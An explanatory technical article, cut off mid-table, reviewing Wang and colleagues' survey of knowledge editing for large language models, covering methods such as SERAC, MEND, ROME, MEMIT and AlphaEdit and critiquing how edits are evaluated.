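# Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models: the survey by Wang and colleagues

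## What is knowledge editing, and what does the survey cover?

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it and, ideally, without disturbing the rest of its behaviour. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Along the way it takes in a great many facts, which stay fixed in its numerical parameters, or weights, when training ends. A model trained on text from 2019 will complete "The president of the USA is" with "Trump", and it will go on doing so after January 2021, when the right answer became "Biden". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, use this change of office-holder as their running example. (The inauguration of January 2025 has since made the corrected answer wrong.)

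Developers could retrain the model on newer text, but with billions of parameters this takes far too much computation to repeat whenever a fact changes. Fine-tuning, which continues the training briefly on a small set of new examples, takes less computation, but still a lot for a large model. A worse problem is that fixing one answer can spoil others, because in most networks the prediction for any one input depends on all the parameters, as *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out.

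Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, measured how much damage fine-tuning can do. They fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on invented facts from the CounterFact dataset. The model then gave the new answer 99.9 percent of the time, and 97.5 percent of the time when they reworded the prompt. On unrelated prompts, however, its answers matched the original model's only 1 percent of the time. ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single weight matrix, preserved 94 percent of those answers and was almost as successful on the new fact, but its success rate fell to 87 percent on reworded prompts. These figures come from one fine-tuning recipe on a 2021 model, so they are evidence that fine-tuning can severely damage a model but don't establish that it always does.

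### The parts of a transformer that matter for editing

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of blocks, each of which revises them. The model then uses the last token's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

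Each block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each position it computes how relevant the other tokens are and adds up information from them in those proportions. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, then processes every token separately through two weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{GELU}(\mathbf{h}\mathbf{W}_1)\,\mathbf{W}_2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ are the matrices, and GELU is a function that lets positive numbers through and pushes most negative ones towards zero. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this layer works like a memory. In their account, each column of $\mathbf{W}_1$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching row of $\mathbf{W}_2$ is a value that the layer adds to the output when the key responds.

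In Wang and colleagues' simplified account, attention gathers "president" and "USA" at the position where the model must produce the answer, and the feed-forward layers supply "Biden". A family of editing methods relies on this account. However, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites an objection that the neurons in these layers may show readable patterns without storing facts in any ordinary sense.

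### The formal definition

Wang and colleagues represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. An edit $e = (s, r, o \to o^*)$ is a request to change the object from $o$ to $o^*$. In the running example, the subject is "president of the USA", the relation is "is", and the object changes from "Trump" to "Biden". The new object need not be true, and many experiments insert falsehoods on purpose.

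A language model takes text and not triples, so the pair $(s, r)$ has to become a prompt $x$. Many prompts will do: "The president of the USA is", "Who is the US president?" and so on. Together they make up the edit's in-scope inputs, $\mathcal{X}_e$. The new object can also take several forms, such as "Biden" or "Joe Biden", and these make up the target outputs, $\mathcal{Y}^*_e$. Definition 1 of the survey then comes to this, with its averages written out as "mean":

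$$\text{minimise}\quad \underset{\text{edits } e \text{ in } \mathcal{E}}{\text{mean}}\;\; \underset{\text{prompts } x \text{ in } \mathcal{X}_e,\ \text{answers } y^* \text{ in } \mathcal{Y}^*_e}{\text{mean}}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f^*(x), y^*)$$

$$\text{subject to } f^*(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}.$$

A method $M$ applies a set of edits $\mathcal{E}$ to the original model $f$ to produce the edited model $f^* = M(f; \mathcal{E})$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the edited model's output departs from the desired answer $y^*$. The inner mean is over the prompts and answers that belong to one edit, and the outer mean is over all the edits. In the second line, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible prompts, $\mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the set of prompts in scope for at least one edit, and the backslash means "except".

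The first line expresses generality, the requirement that the new answer also appear for rewordings, because it averages over every in-scope prompt and not just the one the editor used. The second line expresses locality. After the edit, the model should answer "Biden" however a user phrases the question, and its answer about the prime minister of the United Kingdom should stay exactly the same.

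Taken literally, the second line of the definition rules out changes that should follow from an edit. "Which political party does the current President of the USA belong to?" concerns a different relation, so it lies outside $\mathcal{X}_e$, and the model would have to keep answering "Republican" whoever the new president is. Wang and colleagues cannot intend this, since they later use the same question to illustrate portability, meaning whether facts that follow logically from the edit change too. The definition is consistent with that illustration only if the implied changes are added to $\mathcal{E}$ as further edits. Wang and colleagues also seem to have shifted the boundary as they revised. The introduction in a preprint version treats a question about the president's spouse as a matter of generality, while the journal version uses a question about the "leader" or "head of government",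 which is much closer to a rewording.

Yao and colleagues had published the same two conditions five months earlier, as a function that returns the new answer for in-scope inputs and the original model's answer for out-of-scope ones. They describe out-of-scope inputs as unrelated to the edit, a looser phrase that does not require the answer about the president's party to stay the same. Wang and colleagues recast the conditions as an optimisation problem, which lets them write each family of methods as a special case with different parameters free to change. Their triple-based definition is narrower than that of Zhang and colleagues, who also count inserting a fact the model never had and erasing one without replacing it.

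### Earlier work

The survey's short history begins with Bau and colleagues (2020), who treated one layer of an image-generating network as a memory and wrote new content into it. Wang and colleagues say that Editable Training, by Sinitsin and colleagues, came "afterward", but that paper was out by April 2020, some months before Bau's.

Sinitsin and colleagues required an editor to be reliable, local, and efficient in time and memory, which covers most of today's requirements. They rejected retraining from scratch because it took too much computation, and a lookup table of corrected answers because it would miss paraphrased questions. Instead, they prepared the network for editing during training. They repeatedly made a trial correction with a few steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, and penalised the network if the correction failed or altered predictions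 on other inputs.

One correction to an ordinary small image classifier changed its overall test error by 1.77 percentage points on average, using the best of six variants of gradient descent. A penalty on changing important weights reduced that to 1.24 points. After Editable Training, the same variant without the penalty changed the error by 0.86 points. Editable Training left the error rate before any correction practically unchanged at 6.3 percent, but it took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

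Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) object in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that preparing a model this way may change its predictions. Keeping them close to the original model's requires a second copy of the model in memory during training, which becomes a problem for very large models. Their own editor instead works on an already trained model.

The survey's account of editing facts in transformers starts with Zhu and colleagues (2020), who fine-tuned a model on the new fact under a constraint meant to protect the model's other facts. Work on feed-forward layers as memories followed, and it gave later methods a specific part of the network to target.

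### The survey as a document

The survey's six authors, Song Wang, Yaochen Zhu, Haochen Liu, Zaiyi Zheng, Chen Chen and Jundong Li, are all at the University of Virginia. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 24 October 2023 and a second two days later. The third followed on 14 December, the day the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* received the manuscript, and the fourth on 19 September 2024, three days after the journal accepted it. The journal published the 37-page paper in November 2024 as article 59 of volume 57, issue 3. The survey's newest references date from about May 2024, so it describes the field as of the middle of that year.

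The survey has nine sections. After the introduction, section 2 gives background and distinguishes editing from fine-tuning, machine unlearning and retrieving documents at the moment of answering. Section 3 defines knowledge editing. Section 4 defines six measures of a good edit, although a sentence in section 5 refers to four, presumably left over from an earlier draft. Section 5, by far the longest, reviews the methods. Section 6 catalogues datasets, section 7 covers applications (question answering, fact checking and text generation), and section 8 describes four open challenges and five directions for research. Section 9 is a brief conclusion. Wang and colleagues ran no experiments, so every statement in the survey about how well a method performs relies on other people's tests.

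They justify a new survey by the gaps in earlier ones, and two of the works they discuss are close neighbours.

| Review | First posted | How it sorts the methods | Its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | May 2023 | By whether the original weights change | Fine-tuning and nine editing methods on two datasets; a new test set for portability |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2023 | By where and how the new fact enters the model | None |
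| Zhang and colleagues | January 2024 | By analogy with stages of human learning: recognition, association, mastery | A new benchmark, KnowEdit, and tests on 12 datasets |

Wang and colleagues call the paper by Yao and colleagues a brief overview that lacks a thorough treatment of categories, datasets and applications. This is ungenerous, because the paper, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, has its own categories and, unlike the survey, a controlled comparison. Wang and colleagues cite that comparison when they write that methods such as ROME tend to preserve locality well. They describe Zhang and colleagues' study, which came out after the first version of the survey, as adding experiments with classic methods.

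The survey does add breadth. It places 31 named methods in one scheme, describes them in one notation, and tabulates 22 datasets with the papers that used each. Researchers have continued to cite the three reviews together, as in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025).

The survey sorts the methods into three families. External memorization (eleven methods) leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the new fact in a separate memory or in extra parameters. Global optimization (eleven methods) updates the model's weights by training on the new fact, with some constraints to protect the model's other knowledge. Local modification (the remaining nine), which most other papers call locate-then-edit, finds the weights thought to hold the fact and changes only those.

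## How do the three families of methods change what a model says?

### External memorization

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced SERAC in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. SERAC adds three parts to an existing model: a cache that stores each edit as text, a scope classifier, and a small second language model called the counterfactual model.

Suppose the cache contains "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" and a user asks a new question $x$. For every cached edit, the classifier estimates the probability that $x$ falls within that edit's scope. SERAC then takes the edit $z^*$ with the highest estimate, $\beta$, and applies a simple rule:

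$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The original model $f$ answers as usual when the score is below 0.5. Otherwise, the counterfactual model $h$ answers, taking both the edit and the question as input.

Developers train the two added networks separately. The classifier learns from pairs of edits and questions labelled as in or out of scope, and the counterfactual model learns to answer in-scope questions given the edit as input. Neither requires access to the original model's weights, so the same two networks can serve several models. Each edit takes up about three kilobytes, and the order of the edits makes no difference.

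The drawback is that a different and usually weaker model answers in-scope questions. In the question-answering tests, T5-small answered in place of the much larger T5-large. Most of the errors came from the classifier, though, which was right on 85.5 percent of in-scope questions that required some reasoning, compared with 98.7 percent for the counterfactual model.

IKE, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no second model. It puts an editing prompt before the user's question, and the unchanged model reads both (*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, 2026). The prompt contains the new fact and demonstrations, which are example questions with answers. A retriever selects the demonstrations (*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They are meant to lead the model to use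 the new fact where it applies and ignore it elsewhere. The model has to process all this extra text with every question, and *Persuasion Tokens* proposes replacing it with a much shorter prompt.

GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), stores vectors instead of text. It attaches a codebook to one layer of the model, and each entry has a key (the hidden state that entered the layer when the model processed the edit prompt), a value (a vector trained to make the rest of the network give the new answer) and a radius. When a later prompt produces a hidden state within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. A new edit far from every existing key gets its own entry. If the edit is near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius, and if the answers differ, it splits the region between them.

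### Is external memorization different from retrieval?

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Wang and colleagues exclude it from knowledge editing because it "does not effectively update the inherent knowledge within LLMs". By that standard, SERAC and IKE are not knowledge editing either, because both leave the original weights unchanged, and the old answer returns once someone deletes SERAC's cache or IKE's prompt. The survey's formal definition doesn't support the distinction, because it constrains only the model's answers and doesn't specify where the new fact is stored.

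The methods are also very close to RAG. SERAC's full name includes "Retrieval-Augmented". *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses an editing method, ICE, that just places the new facts before the question, as RAG would with a one-sentence document. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason step by step from edited facts, then use an off-the-shelf retriever to find the stored fact closest to each question. They call the retrieval step RAG and the whole system knowledge editing.

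Some evidence suggests that SERAC does more than retrieve. Mitchell and colleagues tested a version that kept the same cache and classifier but gave the retrieved edit to the original model instead of the counterfactual one. With ten edits on their harder question-answering set, its success rate was 27.8 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for full SERAC. In 2022, then, the system needed a model trained to use the retrieved text as well as a way to find it. But a model trained to use retrieved text is still part of a retrieval system. The original model in that test, T5-large, was also far worse at following its prompt than current models are, so the gap has probably narrowed.

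The remaining difference between editing systems and RAG systems is their purpose. An editing system has to recognise when an edit does not apply and leave the original answer unchanged, and its developers test whether it does. An ordinary RAG system does not have this requirement. This seems a reasonable basis for a distinction, but it is not the one Wang and colleagues draw, and it would count a RAG system built over a store of corrections as an editing system.

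### Global optimization

The survey describes these methods as updating all of the model's weights, and constrained fine-tuning is the plainest of them. Ideally the constraint would keep the model's loss nearly unchanged on every unrelated prompt, but nobody can check them all. Zhu and colleagues therefore limited how far the weights could move:

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi \rVert \leq \delta$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ are the weights before and after editing and $\delta$ is a small number. RecAdam, a later variant, penalises movement heavily at first and gradually gives more weight to learning the new fact. F-Learning first fine-tunes a copy on the old facts, subtracts the resulting weight change from the model to make it forget them, and then teaches it the new ones. A limit on the weights is only a rough substitute for a limit on the answers, however, since a small movement in the wrong direction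 can change many answers.

MEND, the editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, learns to make safe changes. It starts with the gradient that fine-tuning would use, a matrix that gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, and passes it through a small trained network that turns it into a better-targeted change. The gradient's size makes this difficult. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries. Even a linear map from that gradient to the simplest kind of matrix change would need about 137 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as GPT-J has.

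MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. For a single token it equals

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{W}} \mathcal{L} = \boldsymbol{\delta}\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector entering the layer and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ measures how the loss responds to each number coming out. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, which makes this a rank-one matrix, and two vectors of 4,096 numbers describe it completely. The editor network takes in those 8,192 numbers and returns two new vectors, $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}$ and $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$. MEND then changes the weights to

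$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \mathbf{W} - \alpha \sum_{t} \tilde{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_t\,\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_t^{\top}$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$. The sum runs over the tokens $t$, because MEND transforms each token's pair separately and adds the results. The complete change for a longer prompt is therefore not usually rank-one.

The editor network learns from practice edits. MEND computes the gradient from the edit prompt and applies the change, then evaluates the edited model on a rewording of that prompt and on an unrelated prompt. The training loss is

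$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MEND}} = -0.1\,\log p_{\text{edited}}(y' \mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\Vert\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first term decreases as the new answer $y'$ becomes more likely for the reworded prompt $x'$. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's predictions for the unrelated prompt $x_{\text{loc}}$ have shifted. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with over ten billion parameters.

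MEND handles several edits by computing a change for each and adding them up, but these changes interfere with each other. On BART-base, a small question-answering model, the success rate fell from 98 percent for one edit to 67 percent for 125 edits at once.

"Global" is also an odd name for it. In GPT-style models MEND's developers edited only the feed-forward matrices of the last three blocks.

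### Local modification

To find where a model holds a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
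3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but reset one hidden state to its value from the clean run.

If "Seattle" becomes more likely again in the third run, the restored state must carry information that helps the model produce that answer. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is that state's indirect effect.

Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, restoring a feed-forward layer's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as they process its last token, and that attention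 later copies the result to the end of the prompt. (The survey describes tracing as masking key vectors at an intermediate layer and measuring how much probability is lost. The original adds noise at the input and measures how much comes back.)

ROME, from the same paper, writes a new fact into one of these layers. It treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory in which a key $k$, representing the subject, retrieves a value $Wk$, representing what the model knows about it. (Meng and colleagues write vectors as columns, so this $W$ is the transpose of the $\mathbf{W}_2$ in the feed-forward formula above.)

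To find the key $k_*$, ROME places the subject after 50 short random texts and averages the layer's internal activations at the subject's last token. To find the value $v_*$, it searches by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the new object likely, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". It then looks for a matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns the new value for the new key and disturbs the existing keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible:

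$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ records how heavily the existing keys use each direction, and ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

A two-dimensional example shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself, and let

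$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The existing keys use the first direction more than the second. The memory currently returns $(1,1)$ for $k_*$, so the error to correct is $(2,0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac{1}{2}, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $\tfrac{3}{2}$. That gives $\Lambda = (\tfrac{4}{3}, 0)$, and the added matrix is

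$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 4/3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new memory returns $(3,1)$ for $k_*$, as required. An old key $(1,0)$, along the more heavily used direction, now retrieves a value that is off by $\tfrac{2}{3}$, and the value for $(0,1)$ is off by $\tfrac{4}{3}$. ROME has put the larger error in the direction that fewer facts depend on, but it still disturbs both.

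ROME makes one edit at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT drops the requirement that each new key retrieve exactly its new value, and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. It also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, MEMIT finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. MEMIT works upwards and recomputes the activations after each layer, because a change to one layer alters the input to all those above it. The survey wrongly calls this order "top-down".

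In 2022 Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J:

| Editor | New answer to the edit prompt | New answer to a rewording | Right answer on an unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

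The inserted facts were true, and the unedited model already gave roughly a quarter of them correctly. After editing with ROME or MEND, it gave fewer of them correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROME, which was not designed to insert so many facts, and it leaves out SERAC, whose code was not yet public.

### Does it matter where the model stores a fact?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the premise of local modification that an edit should work best where tracing finds the fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers. For every fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the edit's success, measured as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible.

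The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, which may have left little variance for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, along with other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 points. That largest gain came on an artificial task built to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

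They suggest this is because many layers could hold a fact and an edit to one can override what the others contribute. They still see some value in tracing, since it pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. They also warn that their results cover only short English prompts and models of at most six billion parameters.

ROME and MEMIT's developers chose the layers to edit once per model, from averaged tracing results, and every fact goes into those same layers. This undercuts the survey's account of the family, which writes the locating step as a function of the edits, as though each edit led to its own weights. Because the layers don't depend on the fact being edited, the success of these edits is weak evidence that the facts were there to begin with.

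### AlphaEdit and two methods from 2026

MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones, so each batch of edits can do a little more damage. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove the trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use. They estimate the old keys $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions in which $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is practically zero, known as its null space. A projection matrix $P$ then strips everything else out of the proposed change $\Delta$, so that

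$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that all the old keys lay along the first direction. Ignoring a small penalty on large changes, AlphaEdit would then add

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,1)$ would still retrieve $(3,1)$, and $(1,0)$ would retrieve the same value as before. Another term in the objective preserves the facts that earlier edits inserted.

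Real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, where the eigenvalue measures how much the keys use a direction. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys at the edited layers. After 2,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 98.9 percent of edit prompts, compared with 65.7 percent with MEMIT. Its score on prompts about similar subjects fell from 89.5 percent to 67.9 percent, compared with 51.6 percent with MEMIT, so behaviour still changed substantially despite the proof. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures and found that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

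*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to constrained fine-tuning but trains only selected feed-forward layers. The model first writes out its reasoning about the question, then the researchers replace its final answer with the new one and train on the result. A token stops contributing to the training once its probability has risen by a set ratio over its pre-edit value. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, because a model can learn a fact in training and still fail to produce it when writing freely. In this stage, the model generates several complete answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

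Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, concentrate on when an edit should take effect. They leave the matrix $W$ alone and add a gated term to its output:

$$F(h) = Wh + U\,g(h)$$

Each column of $U$ stores one new fact, and the gate $g(h)$ keeps that column at zero unless the hidden state $h$ matches the edit's learned "address". Training includes difficult negative examples about the same subject, so that an edit to someone's birthplace does not affect questions about their employer. After 839 to 1,301 edits, ALOE gave the new answer at least 95.5 percent of the time and preserved at least 98.1 percent of unrelated answers on every model and dataset. It gave the new answer to only 22 to 47 percent of rewordings, because the gates rarely opened for them. In the same tests, GRACE recognised almost no rewordings.

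### How well do the three families divide the field?

The newer methods do not fit the survey's scheme neatly. EtCon could be classed as global because it is fine-tuning, or as local because it trains only the layers that its developers think hold facts. ALOE adds neurons inside a feed-forward layer, yet under the survey's rules it belongs to external memorization, along with T-Patcher, an earlier method that also adds neurons to a layer.

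Some older methods are awkward too. ROME appears under two subheadings of local modification, "groundtruth-based" for its weight update and "prompt-based" for causal tracing. These are two steps of one method, so the subheadings do not classify methods at all. MEND is the hardest to place, and other researchers disagree about it:

| Source | Classes | Where MEND belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | External memorization; global optimization; local modification | Global optimization |
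| Fang and colleagues | Methods that modify parameters; methods that preserve them | Modifies parameters, by their definition |
| Fu and colleagues | In-context editing; side memory; locate-then-edit | No obvious place |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | In-place edits; edits with external assistance | External assistance, as meta-learning, by their definition |
| Li, Xu and Xu | Parametric editing; selective access | Parametric editing |

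Meta-learning here means training one network to update another. This term describes MEND better than "global optimization" does. But grouping MEND with external memories is misleading, because its editor network is no longer needed once it has changed the model's weights.

The survey's strongest distinction is between methods that change the original weights and methods that preserve them. When a method preserves the weights, an operator can undo an edit by deleting an entry, but has to keep the extra parts running and depends on them to detect when the edit applies. A model with changed weights runs like any other, but later edits can damage earlier ones. The survey's further distinction between global and local methods is weaker. ROME changes one matrix and MEND changes a few, and the clearer difference is that ROME solves an equation for the change while MEND uses a trained network to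 predict it.

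## How is an edit tested, and do the tests show that it worked?

### The survey's six measures

Wang and colleagues define six measures of a good edit. Four of them apply to a single edit, such as changing the president of the USA from "Trump" to "Biden":

| Measure | Example prompt | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "The president of the USA is" (the edit prompt itself) | "Biden" |
| Generality | "Who is the head of government of the USA?" | "Biden" |
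| Locality | "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" | Whatever the model answered before the edit |
| Portability | "Which political party does the current President of the USA belong to?" | "The Democratic Party" |

Portability also covers the reversed fact, so that "Joe Biden is the president of" should lead to "the USA". Each score is the share of prompts that the edited model passes. For locality, this is

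$$\mathrm{Loc} = \underset{x \in \mathcal{O}_e}{\text{mean}}\;\mathbb{1}\{f^*(x) = f(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}_e$ is a sample of out-of-scope prompts and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula compares the edited model with the original, so it makes no difference whether the original answer was true.

The other two measures need many edits. Scalability is the drop in accuracy when the method applies all the edits together instead of applying each one to a fresh copy of the model, so a lower score is better. If accuracy drops from 98 to 67 percent, the score is 0.31.

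Retainability is for edits made one after another to the same model. Writing $A_i$ for the accuracy after $i$ edits, the survey averages the change from each edit to the next:

$$\mathrm{Ret} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(A_{i+1} - A_i\right) = \frac{A_n - A_1}{n-1}$$

The second equality holds because every accuracy except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The score therefore depends only on the first and last accuracies. If one model's accuracy over four edits is 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and another's is 0.95, 0.10, 0.10, 0.55, both score −0.133, even though the second model failed almost completely for half the edits.

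Dividing by $n-1$ also makes a large loss of accuracy look small when there are many edits. A model whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to zero over 1,000 edits scores −0.00095, which looks far better than −0.133. A plot of accuracy against the number of edits would avoid both problems.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Most papers test their methods on two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. The new answers in zsRE are mostly true. CounterFact, which was introduced with ROME, has 21,919 edits whose new answers are all false, so that a model can't pass by already knowing the answer.

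| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Who is the Sun Public License named after?" → "Sun Micro Devices" | "Pierre Curie's area of work is" → "medicine" |
| In scope | "The Sun Public License has been named for whom?" | "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of" |
| Out of scope | "What continent is Mount Whillans found on?" | "Robert A. Millikan's area of work is" (still physics) |

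The survey's table of datasets seems to swap the two formats, listing zsRE's inputs as statements and CounterFact's as questions. The format matters. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited zsRE facts in question form and then prompted the model with the start of a statement, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". After successful edits, the model still failed to complete the statement correctly about 70 percent of the time.

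CounterFact's standard score is also more lenient than the survey's definition of accuracy. An edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else.

Two of the survey's statements about these tests are wrong. One is that CounterFact's in-scope prompts involve "distinct yet semantically related subjects", which describes the out-of-scope prompts. The in-scope prompts reword the edit and keep its subject. If an edit changed Curie's field to medicine, an evaluator who followed the survey would reward a model for changing Millikan's field to medicine too.

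The survey also says that SERAC, the method that stores edits in a cache, "can perform a maximum of 75 edits", but 75 is only the largest number that Mitchell and colleagues tested. SERAC's performance had hardly declined by then, whereas MEND had almost completely failed. They warn that the cache could grow without limit if editing never stops, but at three kilobytes per edit, a million edits would take up about three gigabytes.

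### Letting the model answer freely

Even a correctly described test can be too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether editing could correct models' mistakes on ordinary questions. They built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing collections: Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. One record contains the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the answer "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 supplied the rewording, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and the locality question came from zsRE.

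They edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly, starting from a fresh copy each time. Six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent accuracy on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. The best was FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains only on the answer's tokens, at 61.1 percent. ROME reached 58.5 percent, MEMIT 55.2 and MEND 33.3. The two methods that store edits outside the original weights did worst. WISE, which keeps them in a side memory, reached 21.6 percent, and GRACE reached 1.2.

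This drop comes mostly from the change of test, not from the new questions. When Yang and colleagues scored the QAEdit edits in the usual way, the average over three models was 95.6 percent. Under their more realistic test, it was 38.9 percent. The same change of test lowered the average from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact.

Their test differs from the usual one in four ways:

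- **Input.** The usual test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit. Theirs puts an instruction, "Please answer the question:", in front.
- **Generation.** The usual test relies on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it predicts each next one. The model receives "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", whatever its own first word would have been. In their test, the model continues from its own words.
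- **Length.** The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Theirs lets the model stop by itself.
- **Scoring.** The usual test gives partial credit for each matching token. In theirs, another language model judges the whole answer right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects on 3,000 QAEdit questions with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their results can be arranged so that each row adds one change to the row above:

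| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
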